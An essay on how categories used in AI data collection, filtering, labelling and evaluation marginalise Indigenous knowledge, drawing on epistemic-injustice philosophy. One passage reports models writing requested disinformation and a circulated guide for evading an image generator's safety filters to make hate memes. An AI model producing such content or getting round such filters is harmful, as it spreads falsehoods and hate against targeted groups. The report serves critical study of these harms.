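# Indigenous Knowledge, the Categories in AI Data, and Pluralistic AI Development

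## What the claim is, and where categories enter AI data

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from large collections of text, images and other records. Before training, people decide which records to collect, label what is in them, sort them and discard many. They do this using categories such as languages, school subjects, grades of quality and names for the things in a photograph. Most of these categories come from a few dominant cultures. Critics, some of them Indigenous engineers and scholars, argue that AI built this way marginalizes Indigenous knowledge and that developers should accommodate several ways of categorizing the world.

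Indigenous peoples are descended from those who lived in a territory before others colonised or settled it. They identify as distinct and keep their own institutions. Examples include the Navajo and Cherokee in the United States and the Māori in Aotearoa New Zealand.

Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*. They relay a long-standing criticism that Eurocentric ideologies shape AI and that the systems then reproduce those assumptions in the categories they learn. They also propose treating Indigenous knowledge systems as alternative foundations for designing AI, rather than only adding Indigenous material to existing datasets. The factual claim about what categories do to knowledge could be true even if the proposal turned out to be unworkable, so the two need separate evidence.

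### The sage photograph

At the American Indian Science and Engineering Society's annual conference in Phoenix, Arizona, in September 2021, three people ran a workshop on teaching heritage to AI: Chamisa Edmo, a technologist and citizen of the Navajo Nation; Tracy Monteith, a senior engineer at Microsoft and member of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians; and Davar Ardalan, a journalist and founder of the start-up IVOW (Intelligent Voices of Wisdom). They showed Native American students a series of images and asked for tags, the descriptive words that developers use to train photo recognition software. Then they compared the students' tags with those of a widely used image recognition app.

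Cipolle (2022) told the story in the New York Times article *How Native Americans Are Trying to Debug A.I.'s Biases*. One image showed ceremonial sage in a seashell. The students' tags included "sage", "sacred", "medicine", "protection" and "prayers". The app's top tag was "plant", and its lower-ranked tags included "ice cream" and "dessert". Another image, from about 1884, showed hundreds of uniformed pupils of the Carlisle Indian Industrial School standing in rows outdoors. The US government ran the boarding school for Native American children. The students tagged the image "genocide", "tragedy", "cultural elimination", "resiliency" and "Native children". The app returned "human", "crowd", "audience" and "smile", though few of the children are smiling.

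Ardalan had described the same event five months earlier in Silicon Republic's *Can AI be used to preserve cultural wisdom?* (2021). That account adds that the participants, educators as well as students, worked in small teams and wrote a caption and seven tags for each image. It also differs from the newspaper's account. The sage lies in a small wooden bowl, the teams' caption is "ceremonial preparation", and the app labels the image ice cream and a dessert with more than 95 per cent confidence. There may have been two photographs, or two runs of the app. Neither account names the app, so nobody can repeat the test. A later summary on an AI education site, *Native Processing*, kept "ice cream", dropped "plant", and described the Carlisle pupils as Navajo children.

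The dropped tag, "plant", matters because it is correct, and the students in Ardalan's account wrote "plants" too, but the app's answer leaves out everything that makes this sage different from a houseplant. "Ice cream" is an ordinary recognition error that any unfamiliar object can cause. Cipolle reports that Monteith blamed a lack of proper training data, and Ardalan pointed out that similar apps easily recognise a St. Patrick's Day celebration because pictures of it are abundant. Lack of data surely explains "ice cream", and a few thousand more photographs labelled "sage" would probably fix the error. But they would not produce "prayers" or "medicine" unless somebody had put those words on the list of labels and somebody else had judged them true of the picture. The same goes for "genocide", which no one can identify from a school photograph without knowing what the school was for.

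A shortage of examples and a poor set of categories are separate faults, but critics often confuse them. Vidanaarachchi and colleagues themselves cite an eye-screening tool that gave Aboriginal patients many false positives after its developers had trained it only on data from Chinese clinics. The fault in that case was the sample, since nobody disputes the category of eye disease.

The workshop used only a few pictures that the organisers picked and one unnamed program, so it proves that the failure can happen but not how often it does. It also shows very clearly what a category problem looks like when the people whose knowledge is at stake write the labels themselves.

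### Indigenous knowledge, category schemes and ontologies

Indigenous knowledge is what an Indigenous people knows and how it holds that knowledge, including who may tell it, where and when. Databases handle this second part badly.

Some of this knowledge is tied to a place and its language. *Holes in the web*, a 2025 Aeon essay by a researcher on responsible AI at Cornell University, cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. The study found that more than 75 per cent of 12,495 distinct plant uses were known in only one local language.

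Other knowledge consists largely of relations. IVOW's *Indigenous Knowledge Graph* retells the Cherokee account of the Three Sisters, in which people plant corn, beans and squash together. Selu, the corn, goes in first; Tuya, the beans, climbs her toward the sun; and the broad leaves of Kayvsequa, the squash, keep the soil from drying out. Separate entries for the three crops would each be accurate but would omit these relations.

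Rules about who may share knowledge can also be part of that knowledge. Alva Lim, who co-founded a group that records traditional cooking in Timor-Leste, asked colleagues who were going home to their villages to collect recipes from older relatives. She told Omaar in *5 Q’s for Davar Ardalan, founder of IVOW AI, and Alva Lim* that her colleagues hesitated because rules govern who may ask, how they may ask and who has permission to answer. A recipe copied into a spreadsheet doesn't include these rules.

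Much Indigenous knowledge was never text. *Creating Spaces for Indigenous Ontologies* lists songs, dances, weaving, dreaming, hunting practices and the quipu (the knotted cords of the Andes) among the forms of this knowledge, and argues that Western text-based systems look superior to them because institutions support text.

A category scheme is the set of labels, and the relations between them, into which people sort the contents of a dataset. Hojel, Pust, Romanski and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, give an exact version for a collection of 23.6 billion web pages. Their scheme is a finite set of categories C₁, …, Cₖ, and each category Cᵢ has a finite, non-empty set of labels Lᵢ. Every document d then receives

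T(d) = ((λ₁, μ₁), …, (λₖ, μₖ)),

where λᵢ is a primary label from Lᵢ, and μᵢ is either a different label from the same set or a blank. The blank exists only for the second label, so every page must take a first one, although some of the twelve categories include "Unclassified" or "Indeterminate" for hard cases. The developers fix all the labels in advance. No page, however strange to them, can add one.

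Hojel and colleagues also require a scheme to be "correct", meaning that annotators, human or machine, should give the same document the same label far more often than they would by chance. This tests only whether annotators agree, so if they all label a page about the Three Sisters as folklore, the scheme passes on that page whether or not a Cherokee farmer would label it that way.

Any such scheme rests on an ontology, meaning a system's assumptions about what exists, how things relate and what counts as evidence about them. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a tree. A botanist may think of the minerals the tree takes in from neighbouring fungi, while a spiritual healer may think of trees that whisper to one another and accept those minerals as gifts. Robin Kimmerer, a moss ecologist and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, writes about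 trees in both ways at once without treating the two as rivals, but a data field called "species" can record only the botanist's view.

Developers with good intentions must still choose an ontology. IVOW built its graph of Indigenous recipes and stories to correct the faults that the Phoenix workshop displayed. Its developers split each recipe into title, ingredients, instructions and additional information, linked the material to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and marked every item as modern, historical or mythical. A storyteller may disagree with the judgement about evidence that the label "mythical" implies.

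### Does the criticism reach language models?

The sage app sorted pictures into labels that people had chosen beforehand. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly without such labels. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) over trillions of words. The right answer is whatever the writer wrote next, so no annotator has to supply it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts web corpora with ImageNet, a famous set of labelled photographs collected according to an explicit hierarchy of concepts. A web corpus, by comparison, contains every page that passes some filtering rules and has no inherent structure. If so, a criticism developed from labelled images might not apply to text at all.

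Settling this requires tracing each step in making a model to see where someone's categories affect the process.

Categories first enter AI data through the choice of sources. Most open projects begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to the Aeon essay, English makes up 44 per cent of it, Hindi 0.2 per cent and Tamil 0.04 per cent, though Tamil has more than 86 million speakers. Knowledge passed on by word of mouth is absent unless someone has written it up. Sources are also selected by size. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with unusually full documentation, considered a source for pretraining only if it had enough text to affect the model's abilities at that scale, and held small but valuable sources for a shorter, later stage. Very few Indigenous archives could meet that condition. Categories that interested the developers were expanded by repeating material, so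 that 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages became 152 billion, more than four times as many.

Removing duplicates comes early too, and it hardly involves categories. It took the Essential-Web collection from 248.4 billion pages to 70.5 billion.

Language identification software then labels each piece of web text with a language, so that developers can keep or discard it. Hojel and colleagues wanted English text and discarded pages that scored below 0.6 for English, which removed about half of what was left. Pages that a detector had marked as likely mathematics or web code skipped this test, so the filter could keep a page of algebra in Quechua but would discard a Quechua page about growing potatoes. Language identification software is also known to mislabel text in smaller languages.

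Categories are least visible in the filters for quality. Some of these filters use simple counts. The Essential-Web rules reject any page with fewer than 50 words, and any page with more than half of its characters in repeated ten-word sequences. The repetition rule is sensible protection against spam, but it would also reject the transcript of a chant with a long refrain. Other filters are statistical. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a widely used one that learned to distinguish general web text from instructions written by a language model and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. The filter treats writing that resembles those two sources as good. One large dataset includes only the top tenth of pages by this score. Hojel and colleagues also have a model grade pages for "technical correctness", and the description of the highest grade mentions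 formal proofs and precise calculations.

Many developers now also label text by subject, which weakens the objection considerably. Wettig and colleagues observed that web text lacks structure and sorted it into 24 topics and 24 formats, drawing on sources including a web directory, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's ontology. They merged rare categories into larger ones, placing agriculture with mining and manufacturing under "Industrial" and cooking recipes under "Tutorials". *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) started instead from a public-domain relative of the Dewey Decimal library classification, found parts of it out of date, and regrouped its codes to suit current research needs. It put agriculture in an engineering group that also includes military science. Developers do, then, revise inherited categories they find unhelpful, but they revise them to suit their own needs.

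These labels let a developer change the proportions of topics and formats in the training data, though labelling alone removes nothing. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of topics, did the same for formats, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on two standard tests. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, the predicted best mixture had much more science and technology. With mixtures tuned to both tests, the average score over nine tests rose from 51.6 to 54.6 per cent. But these tests cannot measure the loss of knowledge that their questions don't cover.

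Annotation is the work of attaching labels or ratings to data for training or testing a model, and at this scale other models do most of it. Hojel and colleagues had one language model label a sample, then trained a much smaller one to reproduce those labels across the whole collection. Wettig and colleagues also adjusted their categories to suit the model, merging comment sections with discussion forums because it could not classify certain pages confidently as one or the other. Merging categories for this reason can erase a distinction that matters to the people who wrote the pages.

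After pretraining, developers usually collect preference ratings. People (or models) compare several answers to a question, and developers then train the model further towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. Haghighi and colleagues note that raters typically get a limited set of options. If every answer describes a tree as timber and chlorophyll, raters cannot favour one that describes the tree as somebody's relative.

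The test questions come last, but they also affect all the earlier steps, because developers keep the data that raises the scores. Olmo 3's developers chose benchmarks to prioritize science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, and used the scores to make decisions about data.

The objection is therefore right about next-word prediction but wrong about most of the process around it. Still, it changes the claim. An image classifier with a closed list of labels cannot output "prayers" if the word is not on the list, whereas a language model can produce any sentence. If a Cherokee author has written about beans as a sister, and the page has survived the filters, the model learns from her words as she wrote them. For language models, the criticism has to be about likelihood: what is common in the data, what survives selection, and what the model produces by default.

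Some evidence suggests that the last of these is a problem even when the data are varied. Haghighi and colleagues put 14 questions to four chatbots and concluded that the training data contained diverse views of what exists, but that these mostly stayed hidden in the answers. When they asked GPT-3.5 which ontologies would refuse its definition of a human being, it listed some, so the material was evidently there. The evidence is thin because they asked each chatbot each question only once, the systems are now several generations old, and they could not inspect the training data. The Aeon essay suggests that less common views may stay hidden because training favours the most probable continuation. If 60 per cent of texts name pizza as a favourite food and 10 per cent name biryani, a model may answer "pizza" far more than 60 per cent of the time and "biryani" hardly ever. These figures are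 invented, but if the effect is real, adding more Indigenous text to the training data would help less than one might hope.

### Four ways to lose knowledge, and the question of intent

Categories can marginalise knowledge in four ways.

- Left out: there is no category for it. To an English-only filter, a page in Navajo is merely not English, and it goes.
- Misfiled: it lands in a wrong category. Edmo recalled an app that identified a Native American person in regalia as a bird.
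- Replaced: a dominant answer appears in its place. When Haghighi and colleagues asked an image generator for a tree, it drew a lone trunk without visible roots, and did so again when the user mentioned being from Iran or wrote in Persian.
- Stripped of context: the content survives without its relations and permissions. MIT Solve's *Restoring the Record* (2025), a proposal from an Indigenous-led team, describes archives that hold Indigenous material while their records omit the contributors' names and have no standard place for consent or refusal.

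One item can have several of these problems at once. The sage was misfiled as dessert and, under the correct tag "plant", stripped of context. More data may correct the misfiling, but it can make the loss of context worse, because it means collecting more material without the rules that came with it. This is one reason many advocates talk less about accuracy than about Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands and their knowledge. Philosophers approach the first of the four problems through hermeneutical injustice, the wrong people suffer when shared concepts are inadequate for making their experience or knowledge understood.

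Some critics say "suppression" where others say "marginalisation", but the words mean different things. Marginalisation is an outcome that can come about without anyone wanting it, and one can establish it by looking at what a dataset contains or what a model answers. Suppression suggests that somebody acted against the knowledge. The US government's boarding school at Carlisle is a fair candidate, and the students in Phoenix said as much with the tag "cultural elimination". An English threshold of 0.6 is not obviously suppression. The people who set it wanted a large English dataset with plenty of mathematics and code, and nothing in their account suggests hostility to anyone.

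There are two arguments against drawing the line at intent. The Aeon essay takes from the Italian philosopher Antonio Gramsci the idea that power works through everyday norms as well as force, so that one tradition's knowledge comes to look like plain objectivity and nobody needs to attack the others. Vidanaarachchi and colleagues argue that the harms they list are the "predictable consequence" of building systems on generalised data, rather than glitches. Predictability matters because a developer who has no idea that a filter removes nearly everything in a language is in a different position from one who has seen the figures and keeps the filter anyway.

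It seems best to reserve "suppression" for cases in which someone either aims at the loss or knows of it and carries on when they could do otherwise. Showing this requires evidence of what people knew and what alternatives they had. Evidence about datasets and outputs can support only the weaker word. Both can also occur at different stages of the same history. If a government spends decades trying to end a language, few people will be left to write web pages in it, and a developer who later drops the language because there is too little text may never have heard of the policy.

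## The philosophical argument that a category scheme can wrong people

Whether a developer meant to exclude a language, or knew that a filter would exclude it, bears on how much to blame the developer. Philosophers have asked a further question: can people suffer an injustice through a set of categories when nobody is to blame? Several books and papers contain pieces of an argument that they can. Put together, it runs like this:

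1. Every category scheme keeps some distinctions and drops others.
2. Which ones it keeps depends on the purposes of the people who build it.
3. Software applies the scheme to far more material than its builders could sort by hand.
4. The people whose knowledge it sorts cannot revise it.
5. Therefore the scheme wrongs these people as knowers, that is, as people who know things and can tell others.

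Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims that hold up with some revisions. Step 5 does not follow from them, and the more interesting philosophical question is what would make it follow.

### The steps about classification

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, examined systems for classifying diseases, nurses' work and, in apartheid South Africa, race. They hold that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They call this inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". Step 1 is true almost by definition. For example, the scheme for web pages described earlier has a finite number of labels, so some pages that differ must get the same label.

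Step 2 needs a qualification, because a critic cannot infer the builders' purposes from the categories alone. Purpose explains some schemes very well. Bowker and Star cite the US immigration service's decision to treat some races and classes as more desirable than others, which led to quotas favouring affluent people from northern and western Europe. But other standards, including those for videotape recorders, arguably won because they reached the market at the right time, and some developers of web datasets merged categories only because a model could not tell them apart.

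Step 3 concerns AI. People and institutions settle the meaning of unclear words all the time, but Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe three differences when a language model does it. First, models are cheap and always available, so any habit a model has in reading a word affects a huge number of cases. Second, users may treat a model's reply as final when they would argue with a friend's. Third, a court or medical body that defines a term has a name, a procedure and usually some route of appeal. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its whole library catalogue, to comply with a law against books depicting "sex acts". Their point about final answers is the least certain, and they hedge it themselves. Scale can increase the harm a scheme already does, but it cannot make a harmless scheme harmful.

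Step 4 is false as it stands. Gay and lesbian campaigners got the American Psychiatric Association to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its data collection. Multiracial people and their families had marched on Washington over the issue. Bowker and Star describe both campaigns and add that many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change on race because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. So people sorted by a scheme do not always want the same revision.

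Both campaigns had a known list to object to and an organisation to lobby. Someone whose family recipes failed a quality filter usually has neither. Some developers publish their labels in full, which makes criticism possible but doesn't give critics a vote. A safer version of step 4 is that people whose knowledge AI developers sort rarely have a practical way to contest the sorting. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) builds a design framework on this point, arguing that because no system can be neutral, developers should make each system's leanings visible and open to challenge.

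People can also change a scheme without lobbying anyone because, unlike quarks, they react to how they are classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking spent decades studying classifications such as multiple personality and the poverty line. In *Kinds of People* (2007), he described his interest in how classifications affect the people they classify, and how those effects then change the classifications. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, he called this the "looping effect" and the people "moving targets". Tsou (2025), who examines Hacking's arguments critically, gives the example of depression. People with the diagnosis may act as the stereotype suggests, and the diagnosis may then need revising.

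Sage doesn't react to the word "plant" either, so for much Indigenous knowledge the loop would have to run through the people who hold it. If young people learn from software that a ceremony is folklore, some may come to treat it as folklore, and later data would then seem to confirm the label. Hacking's work makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. Any such loop may be rather one-sided, because a model's training data stay fixed until developers collect more, and people can adjust to a label much faster than that.

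Even the repaired steps do not establish step 5, because all four also hold for VHS, the videotape format that beat Betamax. Its designers made a selection for their own purposes, manufacturers applied it to millions of machines, and owners of Betamax recorders had no practical way to contest it. Those owners had reason to be annoyed, and Bowker and Star suggest that even choices of this kind carry some moral weight, but nobody had wronged them as knowers. Reaching step 5 also requires explaining what it is to wrong someone as a knower.

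### What it means to wrong someone as a knower

Most writers on the subject start from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which argues that a person can be wronged specifically as a knower and describes two ways this happens.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, illustrate it with Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents who reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. Academic investigators later found alarming levels of lead in the water.

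Fricker's second kind, hermeneutical injustice, is the failure of shared concepts mentioned earlier. Her best-known example is the case of Carmita Wood, which *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* (Clanchy, 2026) retells. In 1974 Wood was an administrative assistant at Cornell University, where a professor kept putting his hands on her. She resigned and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and he rejected the claim. She then turned to a women's group, whose members came up with the term "sexual harassment" at one of their meetings.

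Clanchy turns the example into a definition. A person, A, suffers a hermeneutical injustice if and only if:

- (i) it is in A's interest for B to understand something about A; and
- (ii) B does not come to understand it, because A has no concepts available for explaining it to B, or only ill-fitting ones, and hermeneutical marginalisation is at least part of the reason.

People are hermeneutically marginalised when they are excluded from, or have a subordinate place in, the practices that produce and spread concepts, such as journalism, law, politics and academia. A concept is available if both the speaker and the listener know it. It is ill-fitting if the listener tends to draw the wrong inferences from it. Clanchy takes this idea of ill-fitting concepts from the philosopher Rachel Fraser. "He flirted excessively" would probably not have led the official to infer that the professor had seriously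 wronged Wood, but "he sexually harassed me" might have.

The idea of an ill-fitting concept helps explain how a label in AI data can do harm without being false. A reader who sees the story of the Three Sisters labeled "mythical" could easily infer that it contains no information about soil, although the squash leaves do keep the soil moist.

The definition also adds two conditions that the argument lacked. People must have something about themselves that they need others to understand, and a history of exclusion must explain why they lost out. Owners of Betamax recorders met neither condition. Where both hold, a category scheme can be part of the reason why people cannot make themselves understood, and the failure is unfair to them.

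### When people already have the concepts

Wood's case is a poor match for most Indigenous knowledge. Neither she nor anyone else had a word for what the professor had done. The students in Phoenix already had concepts such as "medicine", "protection" and "prayers", which they produced during a workshop, but the software's developers had not used them.

In 2012 the philosopher Kristie Dotson made the corresponding correction to Fricker by adding contributory injustice, in which a marginalised group has produced the concepts it needs but dominant groups refuse to adopt them (Catala 2024, *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*). In the same year Gaile Pohlhaus named this refusal "willful hermeneutical ignorance" in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*. In Clanchy's reconstruction, only the cause in condition (ii) changes. The available concepts now fit badly because B deliberately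 declines to learn A's concepts, or to use them as A does.

Clanchy takes an example from the film *I, Daniel Blake*. A carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a disability benefit, and the assessor asks whether he can walk unassisted, raise his arms and dial a telephone. He can, so she concludes that he is fit to work, and she will not listen when he tries to explain. He needed her to listen, and a new concept would not have helped him.

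Fricker replied in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016) that her account had always allowed for such cases. She puts Wood at one extreme and, at the other, a character in an Ian McEwan novel who is stalked by a religious fanatic. Almost anyone would understand the character's problem, but the police have no box for it on their form. Communities with well-developed concepts that outsiders do not share fall in between. Her example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting them, but the children thought of themselves as citizens, whom the country was in no position to accept or reject.

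The remaining dispute is about fault. For Fricker, hermeneutical injustice has no individual perpetrator, and the hearer who fails to understand is normally innocent. For Dotson and Pohlhaus, the refusal is central. Each account may be right about different developers. Dataset builders who have never come across the ceremonial use of sage are in the position of Fricker's innocent hearer. If someone gives them the students' tags and they decline to look, contributory injustice describes their conduct better. It is unknown which description fits the makers of the unnamed app in Phoenix. Wood's case may still fit some people, because a grandchild whose family lost its language through a school like Carlisle may really lack the words.

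Dotson's approach is also preferable for Indigenous knowledge because it is broader. Fricker is concerned with people's social experiences, and Clanchy's definition with "something about themselves", which covers being harassed but excludes knowledge of when to plant beans. Dotson's notion of epistemic oppression, which Catala quotes, covers any persistent exclusion that hinders people's contribution to knowledge, including their ability to use and, if necessary, revise the concepts that a community shares. It therefore covers the farmer's knowledge of farming as well as her experience of being a farmer. It also changes the role of step 4, because if Dotson is right, being unable to revise the scheme is a large part of the wrong itself.

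Condition (i), which requires that A has an interest in B understanding, limits the argument in a way that its advocates sometimes miss. Where rules restrict who may hear a piece of Indigenous knowledge, its holders may have a strong interest in outsiders *not* understanding. Fricker allows for this. She recalls the novelist Alice Walker's account of growing up in the segregated American South, where Walker's parents talked about white people as if they were the weather and kept their judgements within the community. Fricker values such privacy because it can give people a safe place to develop their ideas. Kim Hall goes further in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (edited by Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus, 2017). Hall discusses pressure on people to declare their sexuality and argues that having to describe oneself in a given set of categories can itself be a harm.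 By the same reasoning, including a restricted ceremony in a dataset may wrong the people whose ceremony it is, when leaving it out might have wronged nobody.

Clanchy argues that people often need to make themselves understood because somebody controls a good and demands an explanation before handing it over, as with unemployment benefits, asylum and some kinds of healthcare. With a sufficiently generous basic income, Wood would not have needed the official to understand her. If a government agency used a language model to sort evidence about which families had looked after a valley, the people living there would need the model's categories to fit, even if they had cared little about AI before. The agency could improve the categories or stop basing the decision on them. Clanchy thinks philosophers have neglected the second kind of remedy, which works whether officials are merely ignorant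 or unwilling to learn.

### If every scheme leaves something out

A sceptic may object that the argument still proves too much, since a botanical database that omits prayers may be no worse than a prayer book that omits chlorophyll. Catala compares concepts to beams of light, which always leave neighbouring areas dark, and she regards this as inevitable and not necessarily a problem. Fricker makes a similar point about ignorance, noting that nobody needs to know how many hairs will be on your head at midnight on your next birthday.

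This is correct about omission as such, so critics need a way to tell harmful omissions from the rest. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose one for language technology (NLP stands for natural language processing). Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify six things:

- the target, meaning who or what has been erased;
- the object of analysis, meaning where to look for the erasure, such as a system's output;
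- the background conditions, which are social or historical patterns that one does not want to reproduce;
- the base knowledge, meaning the information that the output ought to reflect;
- an alternative output, which reflects the same knowledge but reproduces those patterns less;
- the de-emphasis, meaning how the actual output makes the target less prominent than the alternative does.

Erasure is then a de-emphasis of the target compared with such an alternative. In the worked example, a system summarises a news article by saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", when it could have said that police officers shot and killed him. The media have a habit of playing down police violence, and the de-emphasis here comes from grammar that hides who fired. But if the original article did not say who fired, omitting this from the summary is not erasure, because the information was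 never part of the base knowledge.

The sage photograph easily meets most of these requirements. The target is the plant's ceremonial meaning, the students' tags are the alternative, and the background includes boarding schools that set out to end Native cultures. The base knowledge is harder to establish. The app's makers could say that its job was to name visible objects, and ceremonial meaning is not visible. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to make that defense. Liu and colleagues remark that users might expect such a system to draw on knowledge in other languages even if its developers trained it only on English. So an omission that counts as erasure in a chatbot may be acceptable in a tool for identifying plants. This argument does not require relativism about truth, since one can think the botanist is entirely right about sage and still object when a general-purpose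 system leaves out everything else.

This answers the sceptic, but it also means critics need to say what a better alternative would be. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that few did so. One compared each country's share of the world's English speakers with how often a model completes "I am from" with that country's name, but Liu and colleagues ask why the two should match. In another, Mollema objected that models give Western answers to questions such as "What gives life to the body?" but struggled to say what a model should answer instead. Listing every tradition's view would be unhelpful, and choosing one would bring back the original problem.

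The definition does not specify which background patterns are unjust either. Few people would defend Carlisle, so a caption that hides the school's purpose is a clear case. Whether an English-only dataset reproduces an injustice is much more debatable, particularly if its makers describe it as English-only.

Catala's discussion of Fricker offers another way to separate serious omissions from trivial ones. An incidental injustice affects one area of life. The man in McEwan's novel has trouble with the police over his stalker, but not with his bank or his doctor. A systematic injustice affects people across school, work, law and medicine. If Indigenous people already meet ill-fitting categories in those areas, another one in a search engine adds to a pattern, unlike a missing category for Betamax owners. Fricker warns, though, that incidental injustices can also be disastrous for those who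 suffer them.

### Can a model do someone an injustice?

Fricker wrote about people dealing with people. Kay and colleagues extend her account to AI systems that generate text and images, because such systems produce statements that users can take as testimony or explanation, where older classifiers only sorted. They distinguish four forms of generative epistemic injustice:

- Amplified testimonial injustice: a model repeats and magnifies prejudice from its training data. In January 2023 the organisation NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives, and it complied with 80. In March a newer model, GPT-4, complied with all 100. One of the resulting texts denied China's mass detention of Uyghurs.
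- Manipulative testimonial injustice: people deliberately use a model to discredit others. Users of the forum 4chan circulated a guide to evading the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator so as to make white supremacist memes, and investigators at Bellingcat managed to reproduce the results.
- Hermeneutical ignorance: a model lacks the interpretive resources to represent people's experience. Asked for group selfies from various historical periods, the image generator Midjourney drew Native Americans and Japanese warriors beaming like modern Americans. It also drew Spanish conquistadors smiling beside Aztec warriors.
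- Hermeneutical access injustice: people receive worse or different information because of who they are or what language they use. Asked about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

These examples show only that each form is possible. NewsGuard requested the falsehoods, so its test measured how readily the models complied, not what they produce by default. The systems are also several generations old. Only the Midjourney pictures involve Indigenous people, and they come from a slideshow that a blogger wrote about. Their case closely resembles that of the app that returned "smile" for the children of Carlisle. In both cases, a dominant way of seeing a photograph replaced the one its subjects might have given.

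One can also object that "testimonial" is the wrong word here. Testimonial injustice requires a hearer whose prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility. A language model that leaves out a Cherokee account of planting is not responding to a speaker's testimony, and it is doubtful whether a model can be prejudiced against a speaker.

Kay and colleagues have a good reply, which treats the person reading the model's output as the hearer. Among people, testimonial injustice involves giving a speaker too little credibility. With algorithms, they argue, it also involves giving the machine too much, so that people believe its output over the group that the output discredits. This makes the claim coherent, but the claim then depends on how far users trust a model over an Indigenous speaker, which the NewsGuard test did not measure.

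Human hearers are also involved earlier, when people rate a model's answers to help train it. A rater may mark down an answer that relies on an elder's word because it sounds unscientific. If the rater does this out of prejudice, it looks like ordinary testimonial injustice, except that the elder is absent and the judgement then affects everyone who uses the model.

The hermeneutical forms fit most of the problems in this area better, though, because on Fricker's account they need no perpetrator. Kay and colleagues are less clear about who is responsible. They trace a model's hermeneutical ignorance to limits of the technology, which has no body and no life within a culture. They also warn that developers may ignore evidence of the problem, which would make the ignorance wilful. If the limits are inherent, nobody can blame developers for failing to remove them. But developers still choose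 where to deploy a model, and they could avoid selling one as a guide to ceremonies it is bound to misrepresent.

### Does "epistemicide" go too far?

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses a much stronger word, "epistemicide", for the killing of a people's knowledge. His main cases come from European colonial expansion, which destroyed knowledge along with the people who held it.

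Anyone who applies Santos's term "epistemicide" to a training dataset has to explain what knowledge has died. Copying a text into the dataset, or leaving it out, leaves the original in place. A Cherokee farmer whose web page was filtered out still knows when to plant beans. The Carlisle Indian Industrial School is much closer to what Santos describes, because it separated children from the relatives who would have taught them.

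The best case for using the word about AI is indirect. Kay and colleagues argue that if people come to treat generative models as they treat encyclopaedias or web search, the models will shape shared knowledge. They also use Dotson's idea of testimonial smothering, in which speakers who are used to being misunderstood stop telling others what they know. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe lock-in, in which people reuse a model's first interpretation of a term until it becomes the default and crowds out the alternatives. Together with Hacking's looping effect, this suggests how knowledge could disappear without anyone attacking it, if children asked a chatbot and their grandparents stopped offering the answer.

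Each stage in this story is a prediction about what people will do, and none of these works measured any stage in an Indigenous community. Supporting the story would take evidence that people consult models instead of elders and that less knowledge passes between generations as a result. Without that evidence, "epistemicide" describes the policies that suppressed Indigenous languages much better than it describes a data filter. Ending a language can destroy whatever people knew only in that language. A developer who later discards the few hundred web pages that remain in it does much less damage, even if they do it deliberately enough for it to count as suppression.

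## Do Indigenous and scientific categories really differ?

A category scheme can wrong people in the ways philosophers describe only if it differs from the categories those people already use. If Cherokee farmers and botanists sorted plants identically, a dataset with botanical labels would change little besides the words. In the 1960s and 1970s, many researchers who studied how people classify living things thought Indigenous and scientific categories were nearly the same.

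### Evidence that people sort nature alike

The ornithologist Ernst Mayr spent several months with hunters in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea. He recognised 137 species of birds there, and the hunters had 136 names for them. Jared Diamond later counted 110 local names for 120 bird species around one New Guinea village, and a few similar species shared a name. The anthropologist Brent Berlin used to ask a student to sort brightly coloured Amazonian bird skins into piles. Berlin reported that the piles always matched both the groups that ornithologists recognise and those of the Huambisa and Aguaruna Jivaro, who came from the same region as the birds.

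*Transformative Transdisciplinarity* (Ludwig and El-Hani, 2025) describes how such findings grew into a theory it calls convergence metaphysics. According to this theory, nature has real gaps between species, and people everywhere perceive them and so arrive at much the same categories. The theory came partly from new field data and partly from the fashion in psychology for universal mental structures. It was also useful in a dispute among biologists, in which Mayr cited the New Guinea hunters against a colleague who had called species a "mental construct". But brightly coloured birds are an easy test of whether people recognise the same species.

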